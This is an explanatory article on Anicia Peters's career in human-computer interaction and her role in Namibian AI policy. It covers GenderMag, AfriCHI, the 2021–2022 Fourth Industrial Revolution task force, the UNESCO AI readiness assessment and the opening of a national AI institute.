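# Anicia Peters on AI policy and ethics in Namibia and Africa

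## Anicia Peters's career and the African human-computer interaction community

Anicia Peters is a Namibian computer scientist and the chief executive of the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), the state body that coordinates, funds and oversees research in Namibia. Her research field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. In 2021 and 2022 she chaired the presidential task force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a term for the economic change that AI, robotics, big data and related technologies bring. The NCRST has since led preparation of a national AI strategy.

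Her views on AI are influential in Namibia mostly because of these offices. In June 2025 she presented the country's AI readiness assessment in Bangkok at an AI ethics forum held by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, according to Future Media News' *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness at UNESCO* (2025). UNAM's *Behold, Anicia Peters begins her reign* lists social computing, gender and digital technologies, digital health and digital government among her research areas. Her background is not in building AI models, but some of her later work combines HCI and AI. Her speaker biography from the Namibia Oil and Gas Conference, *Anicia Peters*, mentions a Google AI research grant in 2021 and a joint project with the HCI researcher Shaimaa Lazem, which a UNESCO-backed AI research centre placed among its top 100 projects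 worldwide in 2023.

### From the Polytechnic of Namibia to the NCRST

Peters earned a national diploma and a Bachelor of Technology degree in business computing at the Polytechnic of Namibia, now the Namibia University of Science and Technology (NUST). She then completed a master's degree and a doctorate in HCI at Iowa State University in the United States, with a Fulbright science and technology scholarship for the doctorate. After an internship as a user experience researcher at the software company Intuit, she did postdoctoral work at Oregon State University under Margaret Burnett, who had helped found the study of how people who are not professional programmers build and fix software.

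In 2015 Peters returned to Namibia as dean of computing and informatics at NUST, the first Namibian in that post. The University of Namibia made her pro-vice-chancellor for research, innovation and development in June 2020. She told The Namibian that she wanted to set up commercialisation centres across the country (*Unam's new pro-vice chancellor aims for commercialisation centres*).

Peters was appointed chief executive of NCRST in December 2022 and started in March 2023, so accounts of her career date the post to one or the other. The Brief's *Prof Anicia Peters appointed NCRST CEO* (2022) reported the appointment on 16 December 2022. NCRST's *Integrated Annual Report 2022/23* (2024) gives her start date as 1 March 2023 and her term as five years, which would run to the end of February 2028. She still holds the post in 2026, and signed a chapter that year as chief executive in *Building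 artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026). Global Research Council's *Anicia Peters* gives her the same title and names her chairperson-elect, for 2027, of an alliance of science funding councils in sub-Saharan Africa.

### GenderMag: HCI through one piece of research

HCI researchers judge software by what happens when particular people try to use it. One person may discover a button by clicking around, while another gets stuck because they worry about breaking something. Peters worked on GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier), a method for finding such problems where they affect men and women unequally. *GenderMag* (Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016), which she wrote with seven co-authors, sets out the method.

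The method began with a product manager whose company made software that medical practitioners use to customise hearing aids. He wrote to the researchers for help because his product had to work well for both women and men to be competitive. The researchers realised that a decade of studies on gender and software had produced nothing he could use. His company tried a first version of the method in the summer of 2012, when Peters was still a doctoral student in Iowa, so she joined a project that others had begun. Her role is clearer in the paper on the method's first test on real products, which lists her as second author.

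GenderMag is based on five traits, or "facets", that earlier studies found to differ on average between men and women: why people use technology, how they take in information, how confident they are with computers, how they feel about risk, and whether they like to tinker. Burnett and colleagues used these facets to create four imaginary users, or personas. Tim has the facet values most common among men. Abby has values that are common among women and furthest from Tim's. Patricia and Patrick have the same values as each other and differ only in gender.

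| Facet | Tim | Abby | Patricia and Patrick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Enjoys technology for its own sake | Wants what the software can accomplish | Want what the software can accomplish |
| Information processing | Selective: follows the first promising lead | Comprehensive: gathers fairly full information first | Comprehensive |
| Confidence with computers | High | Low | Medium |
| Risk | Tolerant | Averse | Averse |
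| Tinkering | Likes it, sometimes to excess | Avoids it | Like it, and reflect as they go |

All four have the same job, education and mathematical skill. A software team may change the job or hobbies to suit its product, but not the facets.

The team then carries out a "cognitive walkthrough", an older technique for checking whether a newcomer could learn a program unaided. It picks a task and writes down the correct sequence of subgoals and actions. For each subgoal, the team asks whether Abby would have thought of it as a step towards her goal. For each action, it asks whether she would know what to do and whether she could tell afterwards that she had done the right thing. GenderMag adds "why?" to every question and directs the team to the facets for an answer.

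Burnett, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Finding Gender-Inclusiveness Software Issues with GenderMag*, observed teams at three American organisations using GenderMag to evaluate software. One was a state government agency whose operators, most of them women, used a ten-year-old program to record traffic information and pass it on to travellers. When the agency's evaluators reached the subgoal of updating a map, they noticed that the screen did not show the persona Abby where to go next. The next action was to click a button, and one evaluator could not see why anybody would press it. The persona Tim might press it to find out what it did, but the evaluator reasoned that Abby "doesn't tinker so she's going to be hesitant to just push buttons". The team recorded a gender-inclusiveness issue under the tinkering facet, which gave the designers the location of the problem and a reason for it.

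Another team, two men at a technology company, tested a tool that helps developers without machine learning expertise choose an algorithm. The user uploads data, and the tool returns statistics on how several algorithms perform. The first action, clicking a button to choose a file, failed for Abby on both risk and tinkering. Speaking as Abby, one of the men called the system "an unmitigated disaster". The pair found 14 issues, traced five to the facets, and fixed three within two weeks.

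Across the three organisations, the evaluators examined 99 subgoals and actions and found problems in 55. Of these, 25 counted as gender-inclusiveness issues, a quarter of all those examined. An issue counted if the evaluators used one of their persona's facets to identify it, so the figure measures what teams concluded about an imaginary user. The study did not test real women and men on the same tasks or include a comparison group using an ordinary walkthrough. The findings have some outside support. When one of the agency's teams described its findings, the manager had already seen a real operator run into exactly that trouble. Burnett and colleagues also cite a survey in which only about 5 to 10 per cent of the problems found by cognitive walkthroughs were false alarms.

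Results also depended on how carefully a team set up its persona. That same team had given Abby six months' experience in the job and kept assuming that training would cover the gaps. It found issues in only 18 per cent of steps, while the other teams each found them in at least 68 per cent.

The method can teach stereotypes, and it did so at least once. At the third organisation, a participant overheard colleagues saying that they had learned what "women are like". The researchers were already developing two personas, Patricia and Patrick, to counter this. The two differ in gender but have identical facets, which makes it hard to attribute the facets to gender. The researchers kept the personas gendered because, in an earlier experiment, 80 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women drew a man when asked to draw a "user". People would mostly have imagined a persona with no stated gender as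 a man, like the persona Tim. I think this fairly answers the proposal to drop gender, but it does not show that Patricia and Patrick prevent stereotyping, which the field study had no chance to test.

GenderMag has nevertheless spread, with users in 72 countries as of January 2026 according to its own website. Mendez, Letaw and colleagues have generalised the method into a procedure for building similar methods around other kinds of diversity.

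### AfriCHI

GenderMag deals with users whom a development team does not have in mind. African HCI researchers had a related complaint that much of their field's work on African users came from outside the continent. While Peters was still at Iowa State, she and Winschiers-Theophilus (2014) wrote about one side of this, describing HCI practitioners entering "unfamiliar terrain" to work with marginalised communities in Africa.

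Peters initiated the African Human Computer Interaction Conference (AfriCHI), which was meant to give researchers on the continent a venue of their own, and co-chaired its first edition. She sent out the call for papers on 30 October 2015 (Peters, 2015, *CALL FOR PAPERS*). Several biographies call her the founder. PC Tech Magazine's *African Conference for Human Computer Interaction Coming to Nairobi* credits a pan-African team with organising the conference, working with the human-computer interaction (HCI) interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society for computing. The organisers wanted more Africans to take part in HCI internationally, and they wanted the field to learn from methods and designs that people had developed in Africa. Kenya's Ministry of ICT described the purpose as a lasting forum for local expertise.

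The conference met in Nairobi from 21 to 25 November 2016, first at the University of Nairobi and then at a hotel. Microsoft sponsored it, and Microsoft Research took part. Participants came from African countries and seven countries elsewhere. The organisers had invited designers and app developers as well as academics, and some participants worked in neighbouring fields. In *30 Hours in Nairobi*, an account of the week, the machine learning researcher Vukosi (2016) writes that advice from HCI researchers was useful because machine learning applications usually have a human somewhere in the loop. The proceedings, as listed in researchr's *africhi 2016* (2016), include a paper by Karin Amukugo and Peters on whether Namibia's online government services were really "citizen-centric".

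Further editions followed in 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2025. Auala, a Namibian undergraduate at the time, recalls in *Selma Ndapeua Omagano Auala* presenting a co-authored paper for the first time at the 2023 conference in East London, South Africa, and helping to run a workshop there on designing with children. The fifth and latest edition took place in Cairo from 4 to 8 November 2025. Peters, who started the conference, is not among the seven editors of its proceedings, and Lazem is listed first.

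*Who Speaks for African HCI?* (Elmimouni, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cairo meeting, mapped ten years of African HCI research and found that 65 per cent of contributions still came from institutions outside Africa. The African share came mainly from Namibia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. AfriCHI regularly had a majority of African authors, while the mainstream HCI conferences rarely passed 30 per cent. AfriCHI has therefore given African researchers a place to publish, but the wider aim of 2016, a larger African presence in the international field, remains mostly unmet. Elmimouni and colleagues attribute this to funding, editorial practice and training.

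In a 2020 magazine article summarised in Women of IxD's *Anicia Peters*, Peters wrote that HCI was less well known than a decade earlier and that HCI graduates were ending up unemployed because employers did not recognise the work.

She also started the Namibia Women in Computing conference, which first met in 2016, and several local chapters of the ACM, including one for women. UNAM counts four chapters, while other accounts give three.

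### What the law asks of the NCRST

Section 4 of the Research, Science and Technology Act of 2004 established NCRST, which Peters now runs. NCRST lists six duties under its mandate. It must coordinate, monitor and supervise research, science, technology and innovation in Namibia, and promote and develop them. It must also look for common ground between disciplines, expressly including the human and social sciences, and encourage independent thinking. Finally, it must ensure dedicated and systematic funding for research and build links with institutions abroad.

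None of the six mentions AI. The commission does its AI work under its general responsibility for research and technology, and the list gives it no express power to license or forbid an AI product. The NCRST is, however, the national regulator for biosafety, and it earns fees from permits for research and for genetically modified organisms. It has also registered more than 70 research institutions, according to Peters and colleagues.

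Peters sets the commission's course together with its commissioners, who approve its budgets, strategic plans and programmes. The minister responsible for higher education and technology appointed the commissioners who were in office when she arrived. The commission is also limited by its funding. In the 2022/23 financial year, which was almost over when Peters took office, the NCRST had an income of N$40.6 million, of which N$32 million was a government grant and less than N$400,000 came from permits. In her first report as chief executive, she warned that the state was reducing its funding and that this would affect spending on research and innovation, which the Act requires the commission to secure.

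## The task force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, 2021–2022

In July 2021, President Hage Geingob appointed Peters, then pro-vice-chancellor at the University of Namibia, to chair his task force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR). Its eight members served without pay until 30 June 2022. In a statement printed in the Windhoek Observer's *Geingob appoints 4IR Task Force*, the Presidency said the convergence of technologies required "deeper understanding of the disruptive impact of 4IR on society".

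Geingob wanted to know whether Namibia's workers and infrastructure were ready for these technologies, and which policies and laws would help the country benefit from them. According to The Brief's *4IR Task Force hands over Namibia readiness report to Geingob* (2022), four members, including Peters, held senior university posts. The others came from the central bank, the national investment board, the Internet Society of Namibia and the consultancy Deloitte.

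They divided the work into six workstreams:

- infrastructure and national data
- the future of work and skills
- industry, small businesses and investment
- policy, legislation and governance
- research and development
- core 4IR technologies, including AI

A task force member led each of the six workstreams, and Peters sat on all of them. She presented the findings to Geingob and signed the conclusion of the final report. She coordinated the group and spoke for it, but its recommendations do not necessarily all reflect her own views.

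### Why the task force put AI first

Klaus Schwab, executive chairman of the World Economic Forum, introduced the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2015. He described three earlier revolutions, driven by steam power, electricity and digital electronics, and a fourth that blurs the lines between digital, physical and biological systems. The term therefore covers technologies such as 3-D printing and gene editing as well as AI and robotics.

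The Namibia 4IR Task Force's final report, *4IR as an Enabler of Green and Inclusive Industrialisation* (2022), has a short section on why AI is the "dominant" 4IR technology. The task force defined the 4IR in basic terms as smart working with digital technology. A smart factory needs a great deal of data, as well as connected machines, computing power and security to gather and use it. AI cannot work until all of these are in place.

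This is more a definition than a finding, since a different definition would have put another technology first. In practice, it means that AI policy in Namibia has to begin with electricity. Only 56 per cent of the population had electricity, about two-thirds of rural people had none, and 1,300 schools had no internet connection.

### Consultations and survey

The task force consulted more than 160 organisations and about 660 people, mostly in focus groups and interviews at State House. About 400 more attended a conference on 7 and 8 June 2022, where the workstreams presented preliminary findings.

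The task force also ran an online survey, and researchers at the University of Johannesburg led its design. The survey drew 514 responses, 319 from companies and 195 from other organisations such as government agencies and training institutions, but only 116 companies and 76 other organisations completed the questionnaire.

About 11 per cent of the companies that answered the question on technology use had adopted AI, and another 18 per cent planned to. The survey took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents most often named lack of money as an obstacle (77 per cent), followed by lack of knowledge about what the technology could do (32 per cent).

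The task force organised its evidence in a framework with three layers. "Preconditions" covered infrastructure, education and the innovation system. "Future of production" was an existing World Economic Forum index of how ready a country's industry is for technological change. "Broader applications" covered uses outside manufacturing, such as in farming, health and education. These uses matter more to a country that buys most of its technology from abroad.

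### How Namibia scored

Namibia received an overall score only for the production layer. That layer's two parts cover the industry a country already has ("structure of production") and the conditions that would help industry to change ("drivers of production").

The task force first converted each indicator to a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is the lowest acceptable value and 10 the best possible. The economic complexity index measures how varied and sophisticated a country's exports are. Namibia exports mainly gold, diamonds and unrefined copper, and its index was −0.53. Assuming a range from −2.5 to 2.5, which reproduces the task force's result, this converts to (−0.53 + 2.5) ÷ 5 × 10 ≈ 3.9. The size of Namibia's manufacturing sector scored 1.6. The structure score weights complexity at 60 per cent and size at 40 per cent, which gives 0.6 × 3.9 + 0.4 × 1.6 ≈ 3.0.

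The drivers score combines six components:

| Driver | Examples of what it covers | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and innovation | Internet use, cybersecurity, research spending | 20% | 3.9 |
| Human capital | Digital skills, supply of scientists and engineers | 20% | 3.6 |
| Global trade and investment | Trade barriers, credit | 20% | 3.3 |
| Institutional framework | Rule of law, corruption, response to change | 20% | 5.3 |
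| Demand environment | Market size, sophistication of buyers | 15% | 4.0 |
| Sustainable resources | Energy, emissions, water | 5% | 2.5 |

The weighted sum is 0.2 × (3.9 + 3.6 + 3.3 + 5.3) + 0.15 × 4.0 + 0.05 × 2.5 ≈ 3.9.

A country that scores below 5.7 on both parts is classed as "nascent", the least ready of four classes. Namibia is well below 5.7 on both, so the classification is probably right, but it is not very informative because every African country in the comparison is nascent, including South Africa. Namibia would need a complexity score of about 8.4 to reach 5.7 on structure if its manufacturing sector stayed the same size. On the range used above, that means more complex exports than Singapore's. The index measures readiness for advanced manufacturing, so a country could become much better at using or governing AI and still be classed as nascent.

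Namibia's rank among African countries is less certain. The Namibia 4IR Task Force placed it below South Africa, Botswana, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia, and above Kenya, Nigeria, Zambia and four others. But the task force acknowledged that it compared what it called Namibia's 2022 data with the Forum's 2018 data for the other countries, so the ranking leaves out any progress that countries such as Kenya made in those four years.

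The task force also lacked some Namibian figures and filled the gaps with the average for Botswana, Mauritius and South Africa. This affected at least one of its conclusions, that Namibia did relatively well on demand, partly because of its sophisticated consumers and the spread of business among many firms. The figures for both factors were averages of the other three countries, so they are not evidence about Namibia.

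Other indicators depend on the opinions of the 116 companies. The companies rated the population's digital skills 3.1 out of 7, the lowest rating among the African countries compared, but South Africa's was 3.3. Different executives gave these ratings in different years, and a gap of 0.2 is too small to show that Namibia was last. A shortage of digital skills is easier to believe, since 51 per cent of the companies called their own workers' basic coding skills inadequate.

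### The 13 recommendations

The task force made 13 recommendations and proposed which public bodies should be responsible for each. They fall into six groups:

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Coordination | A national 4IR commission; a consolidated national 4IR strategy |
| People | Education reform; a roadmap for the future of work |
| Data and infrastructure | A national data centre; faster building of power and internet infrastructure; a cybersecurity framework |
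| Law and public services | A review of policies and laws; better e-government |
| Money and trade | More funding for the 4IR; fewer trade barriers, especially online |
| Research | More research and development; a national AI institute |

The 4IR commission was meant to clarify who was in charge of technology, since three ministries or offices and the telecommunications regulator all had some responsibility for it and none clearly led. The commission would oversee a strategy covering AI, cybersecurity, education and other fields, and check whether the government was carrying it out. Its members would serve from 2023 to 2028, on secondment or unpaid. They would have one person for project support, a small staff for a body that had to coordinate ministries with their own budgets.

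The **national data centre** was a response to a problem the task force had met in its own work. "Imperfect and incomplete data was one of the biggest issues we faced," Peters said when she gave Geingob the first report in November 2021, according to New Era's *Unreliable data challenges 4IR task force*. She blamed separate systems scattered across government and the private sector. Namibia had not published a labour force survey since 2018, because the statistics agency lacked the money. Ministries' record systems could not exchange data, and some, including those for births, elections and land, were run from countries such as India, China and Russia.

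Peters argued that a national centre would give Namibia control of its own data and help it make better predictions and decisions. The task force also wanted common standards, data sharing and backup sites, which may matter more than the building. The mobile operator MTC told the task force that it had already built data centres and offered their use free for a year, but that even other public institutions did not trust the centres enough to use them. Namibia also had no data protection law, and the task force wanted parliament to pass one quickly.

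Education reform was the largest task. The task force wanted coding lessons from the first year of school, retrained teachers, more vocational training and less learning by heart. It suggested turning disused youth centres into places where unemployed people could learn about AI, robotics and drones. In the survey, 84 per cent of companies rated retraining support for unemployed people as below average.

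Some other recommendations came from specific complaints. Musicians and app developers could not withdraw their PayPal earnings in Namibia, and had to travel to South Africa and open bank accounts there. The task force brought the central bank and commercial banks together to discuss this, without success. It also wanted parliament to consider an AI law, but Namibia had only 14 legal drafters, and a bill on access to information had taken almost six years to pass the National Assembly.

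### The proposal for a national AI institute

Recommendation 13 was to create a national AI institute. Its main purposes would be to coordinate AI research and development, help government and business develop and use trustworthy AI, prepare workers for AI, and keep government agencies informed of each other's AI projects. The task force cited a notice in the US Federal Register for this list.

The institute would do its own research, support new companies and build a pool of experts, some on loan from universities, business and government. It would start with the fields that survey respondents picked as most promising, led by information technology, education and energy. It would also support Namibia's planned green hydrogen industry, which would use renewable power to make hydrogen fuel. It would report to the Office of the Prime Minister, with support from the 4IR commission and the NCRST.

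The institute's duties could conflict. It had to ensure that AI in Namibia was "ethical, responsible, inclusive" and in keeping with Namibian values, but it also had to promote AI and eventually pay for itself. If it earned its income from AI products, it would have a reason to judge them leniently. The task force did not propose a separate regulator to check the institute's work.

The NCRST was one of four bodies proposed to take responsibility for this recommendation. When Peters became the NCRST's chief executive, she became partly responsible for a proposal she had signed.

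### Ethics, inequality and human control

Ethics takes up little of the report's 177 pages. The Namibia 4IR Task Force warned that the 4IR could widen the gap between Namibia's regions, increase gender inequality and racial bias, and make jobs less secure. Stakeholders feared that poor communities would become poorer. The task force wanted the national strategy and the AI institute to deal with these risks but did not explain how either should test a system for bias.

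The task force's report also covers human control only briefly. It describes AI as a "black box" with unexpected consequences and notes a growing view that "humans need to be placed in the centre to control AI", which it associates with a coming Fifth Industrial Revolution. It contains no rule about which decisions a person should make. The UNESCO Recommendation on the ethics of AI, which later became the basis of Namibia's 2025 readiness assessment, appears only in a footnote.

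The task force wanted the labour ministry to consider protecting jobs where automation threatened mass layoffs, until the workers could retrain. Peters sounded less worried in the New Era article *4IR expected to transform labour market*, where she played down fears that robots would cause significant job losses.

### What happened to the recommendations

Many of the people consulted feared that nobody would act on the report. Peters was more hopeful. She told The Brief (2022) in July that the timing was up to Cabinet, but that such reports were "not going to gather dust" because the government was still carrying out the advice of earlier economic panels.

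Peters handed the final report to Geingob on 22 August 2022. She named a lack of advanced digital skills, money and knowledge about possible uses as some of the country's main problems, according to New Era's *National policy changes needed to harness 4IR*. The next day the task force presented the report to Cabinet. "We will be left behind if we sit with folded arms," Geingob told the meeting, according to New Era's *Geingob advises action on 4IR report*, and he asked ministers to discuss the recommendations. Peters said it was "sort of surprising and exciting" that Namibia already had so many of the prerequisites. The education minister, Anna Nghipondoka, pointed out that about 80 per cent of her ministry's budget went on wages, which left little for the reform the task force considered most important.

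In September 2022, Geingob told the United Nations General Assembly that his government was developing the consolidated 4IR strategy, as The Brief's *Namibia develops consolidated national 4IR strategy* (2022) reported. In March 2025, I-Ben Nashandi, the head of administration in the Prime Minister's office, was still calling for urgent action. The Brief's *OPM urges implementation of 4IR Task Force recommendations* (2025) quotes him on the need to reconsider the government's institutions and IT systems because of cybersecurity risks. He also said that the government needed to complete a feasibility study for the national data centre, so that recommendation had not got past the planning stage.

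The AI institute is the clearest success, since it reportedly opened in September 2026. The national AI strategy that the NCRST has been preparing would form one part of the broader 4IR strategy that the task force wanted. It is unclear whether the government ever finished that broader strategy or appointed the 4IR commission meant to track progress on it. Progress on research funding would be easier to check, because the task force set a target of at least 1 per cent of GDP, up from 0.35 per cent in 2014, but it set no deadline.

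## From the Windhoek Statement to Namibia's AI institute

The 4IR task force gave ethics little space, but Namibia's next round of AI policy started with ethics. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO unanimously approved the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). They agreed that AI should be transparent, accountable and inclusive and should respect human rights, and that its developers should pay attention to gender and diversity. The Recommendation's effect depends on what each government does, because it is not a treaty and no court enforces it.

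### The forum of September 2022

UNESCO and the Namibian government arranged a regional forum on AI in Windhoek for 7 to 9 September 2022. The Ministry of Higher Education, Technology and Innovation led the Namibian side, according to New Era's *Forum to interrogate ethical artificial intelligence*. The minister, Itah Kandjii-Murangi, opened the meeting by asking whether African countries were using AI "that embeds untoward biases and inequities". She also said AI for development must not violate the cultural values of the people it is meant to benefit, according to Namibia Economist's *Kandjii-Murangi says Africa should look at how AI can power blue, green*.

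Peters had handed over the task force's final report about two weeks earlier, but her involvement in the forum and the resulting statement is unconfirmed. She was still at the University of Namibia.

Seven countries accepted the Windhoek Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Southern Africa: Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They wanted a common framework for carrying out the UNESCO Recommendation in the region, according to the Media Institute of Southern Africa's *AI Report on Southern Africa*. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, summarises the statement's advice to individual governments. They should update their laws, including to protect personal data used to build and run AI. They should also close gaps in internet access, set up innovation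 hubs to teach AI skills, and strengthen education in science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics.

The seven states and Mauritius agreed to send the statement to ministers of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). In June 2023, SADC's education and science ministers told its Secretariat to write regional guidelines on AI ethics and a programme of action. Two years later, the Secretariat's deputy head told parliamentarians that this work had begun and that the Secretariat was planning a model AI policy and regulatory framework for the region (Kateera, 2025, *Solidarity Statement*). The Secretariat was still developing a regional strategy and framework when Malawi's technology minister attended a later SADC meeting, according to ITWeb Africa's *Southern Africa advances AI governance*.

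National work went faster. By June 2025, all seven countries except Zambia had carried out pilot AI readiness assessments with UNESCO's support.

### How the readiness assessment worked

UNESCO developed its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to help states find out what they still need to put the Recommendation into practice. An assessment covers five dimensions of a country: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technological and infrastructural. It produces a report with a roadmap of policy recommendations, including changes to institutions. The 4IR task force's index, by contrast, gave Namibia a score and placed it in a class.

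Terblanché reports in *Namibia will focus on ethical AI development under UNESCO's guidance* that Japan financed the pilot project in Southern and Eastern Africa. In 2023 more than 80 people from government, universities, business and civil society met in Windhoek to discuss how Namibia should carry out the Recommendation. Alfred van Kent, the senior official at the higher education ministry, complained that foreigners developed many technologies "with limited knowledge of our cultures, languages, and indigenous knowledge". Ndhikwa reported for the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation that other speakers worried about privacy and job losses.

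The assessment was under way by April 2024, and more than 50 other countries were taking part in the same exercise, according to *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia* (Kadhila, 2024). The NCRST carried it out in Namibia with the education ministry and UNESCO. The commission had set up a working group with members from several sectors, which did much of the work.

This arrangement made the NCRST both an assessor and a subject of the assessment, since it is one of the public bodies responsible for technology in Namibia. The commission knew the system well, but it also had an interest in what the report recommended, including a new AI institute.

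### What the assessment found

The main findings under the five dimensions are below. Some come from the report and others from the education minister's summary at its launch.

| Dimension | Findings for Namibia |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | No rules specific to AI; data protection and cybercrime bills not yet law; overlapping mandates |
| Social and cultural | Low public awareness; unequal access by gender, region, income and disability |
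| Scientific and educational | Few AI experts, including among policymakers; too little training |
| Economic | AI research and private investment at an early stage |
| Technological and infrastructural | Gaps in electricity, broadband and curated data |

The assessment, which van der Walt quotes in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*, was most specific in its legal findings. It treated existing technology policies and the draft Data Protection Bill as groundwork, but concluded that Namibia also needed "specific AI regulations" and a "national responsible AI institute". It recommended rigorous testing of AI systems used in critical infrastructure, and suggested including indigenous languages in local AI strategies and updating the national gender policy for digital life.

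Responsibility for digital policy is split among several government bodies. The technology ministry carries out the policy and oversees the telecommunications regulator, the education ministry handles innovation, the Office of the Prime Minister manages the government's own computer systems and data, and the NCRST regulates science. CIPIT notes the risk that these bodies will duplicate each other's work. The task force had made much the same complaint three years earlier.

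On infrastructure, the assessment used education statistics from 2023, when 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools (65.4 per cent) had an internet connection. This is hard to reconcile with the task force's 2022 report, which put the number of schools without a connection at 1,300, because the number online would have had to nearly double in about a year. The task force may have reversed the numbers, since the education ministry has also reported 1,300 schools connected and 671 not, according to Giga's *From Remote Schools*.

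A connection also does not guarantee a usable service, and mobile coverage varies greatly by region. Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* reports that the 2026/27 budget papers put 4G coverage at 99 per cent of the population in the northern region of Oshana and 49 per cent in Kunene in the north-west.

An earlier index of governments' readiness for AI, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, gave similar results. According to the figures MISA reproduces, Namibia scored 35.37 out of 100 and ranked 125th of 181 countries, behind South Africa (77th) and Botswana (110th) but ahead of Zambia and Zimbabwe. It scored highest on data and infrastructure (45.80) and lowest on technology (28.30).

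About six weeks before the assessment's launch in Namibia, Peters presented it at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. She described Namibia's progress against UNESCO's ethical guidelines and its commitment to transparency, inclusiveness, accountability and human rights, according to Kadhila (2025), in *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness*.

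The Namibian launch took place in Windhoek on 11 August 2025. An NCRST researcher spoke there, according to NAMPA's *NCRST Readiness Assessment Report reveals lack of AI regulatory framework* (2025). In a speech read out by her deputy, the education minister, Sanet Steenkamp, said that the lack of an AI strategy "limits our ability to coordinate and govern AI development", and that the absence of specific rules increased the risk of biased algorithms and harm to vulnerable people. Her proposals included a national strategy, an advisory council drawn from different sectors, and ethics teaching in schools, according to Shalihaxwe's *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall*.

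### The NCRST's AI programme and its money

Peters and two NCRST colleagues described what the commission had done about these gaps in a chapter of the International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI*, published in February 2026. Because the chapter is the commission's account of its own work, its claim that the NCRST "is leading AI development in Namibia" is not an independent assessment.

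The AI working group, which the NCRST set up in the 2024/25 financial year, is central to the programme and is now helping to write the national strategy. Peters and colleagues describe three of its technical advisory committees. One advises on AI research and encourages work across disciplines, another deals with data and high-performance computing, and the third promotes training. The working group also recruits experts, who are scarce in Namibia, for these and other committees.

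Peters and colleagues write that Namibia wants women, young people and rural communities to take part in all decisions about AI, but they give no example of a decision in which this happened. Expert committees will not achieve this participation unless the commission also has a way to hear from people outside the committees.

It is unclear how much the NCRST spends on AI. In October 2025 it reported raising N$91.1 million for all of its work. The Brief's *NCRST mobilises N$91m to advance science and innovation* (2025) breaks the total down into N$45 million from the government for operating costs and N$46.1 million from grants, partnerships and sponsors. The money supported AI, biotechnology, renewable energy and entrepreneurship, with no separate figure for AI.

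Judging by the total, the commission's finances seem to have improved under Peters. Its government grant rose from N$32 million in 2022/23 to N$45 million in 2024/25, about 40 per cent before adjusting for inflation, despite her earlier warning of cuts. The N$46.1 million in outside money is harder to compare because the commission calls it a cumulative figure, so some of it may belong to other years.

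The research grants that Peters and colleagues list as investments in AI also vary in how clearly they involve AI. Projects on AI tools for detecting disease early, which the NCRST funded through an African alliance of science councils, clearly do. A project at the Namibia University of Science and Technology (NUST) on food security and "emerging technologies" may or may not use AI. The chapter also mentions a grant of more than N$1 million, connected with the University of Namibia, for processing and selling indigenous food products, but does not explain how this work involves AI. Adding up these grants would therefore overstate what Namibia spends on AI research.

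The commission is running UNESCO-funded projects to bring coding and AI into the school curriculum. New Era's *Unesco, China fuel Namibia's digital future* describes what appears to be the same programme. From 2021 to 2024, more than 3,000 young people and 350 teachers learned coding in after-school sessions. The target for the next phase is to reach every computing teacher and learner in the country by 2029. The first phase began before Peters joined the NCRST, so only part of it can be credited to her time there.

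### The unfinished strategy and the data protection bill

Namibia still had no national AI strategy in February 2026. Peters and colleagues called it "forthcoming" and listed finishing it as a next step, but gave no date. They defended the slow pace as a "foundation-first strategy", meaning the country should have institutions, skills, data and money in place before it commits to a plan. That is reasonable for infrastructure spending but less convincing for deciding which public body is in charge, because a strategy could settle that early and without much spending.

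Two other government plans partly fill the gap. The National Digital Strategy for 2025–2028 covers digital public services and digital skills, and the Sixth National Development Plan, which runs to 2031, includes an AI research centre and a reorganised NCRST.

The data protection law has taken longer. The task force and the governments that accepted the Windhoek Statement asked for one in 2022. A 2023 draft bill would create a supervisory authority, regulate how organisations process personal data by hand or by computer, and give people a remedy against profiling and discriminatory algorithms. In August 2025 the technology ministry planned to bring the bill to parliament the next month, according to The Brief's *Namibia’s Data Protection Bill to be tabled in September* (2025). In January 2026 the government was promising to fast-track the "long-delayed" legislation, CGTN (2026) reported.

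The 2026/27 budget papers show that a cabinet committee had approved the bill and sent it to the justice ministry for further review. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for foreign companies, describes the bill as still in the early stages of the legislative process.

Namibia may also get a law on AI itself. The speaker of the National Assembly, Saara Kuugongelwa-Amadhila, mentioned a draft AI bill in June 2025, according to The Brief's *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws* (2025). Peters and colleagues do not mention the bill in their chapter, but they say the country lacks a framework for governing AI.

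### The opening of the institute

The NCRST opened the National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026, according to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026). The task force had recommended such a body four years earlier, and Peters and colleagues still called it "proposed" seven months before it opened.

The commission organised the institute around four gaps the readiness assessment had identified. These may be the four persistent problems van der Walt lists from the assessment: the missing regulatory framework, limited expertise, weak infrastructure and low public awareness. An institute could do much to improve expertise and awareness by training people. It has less control over the other two, since parliament makes the laws, and building power lines and broadband networks costs far more than a research body is likely to have.

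Peters heads the organisation that opened the institute, but that does not establish what she contributed to its design.

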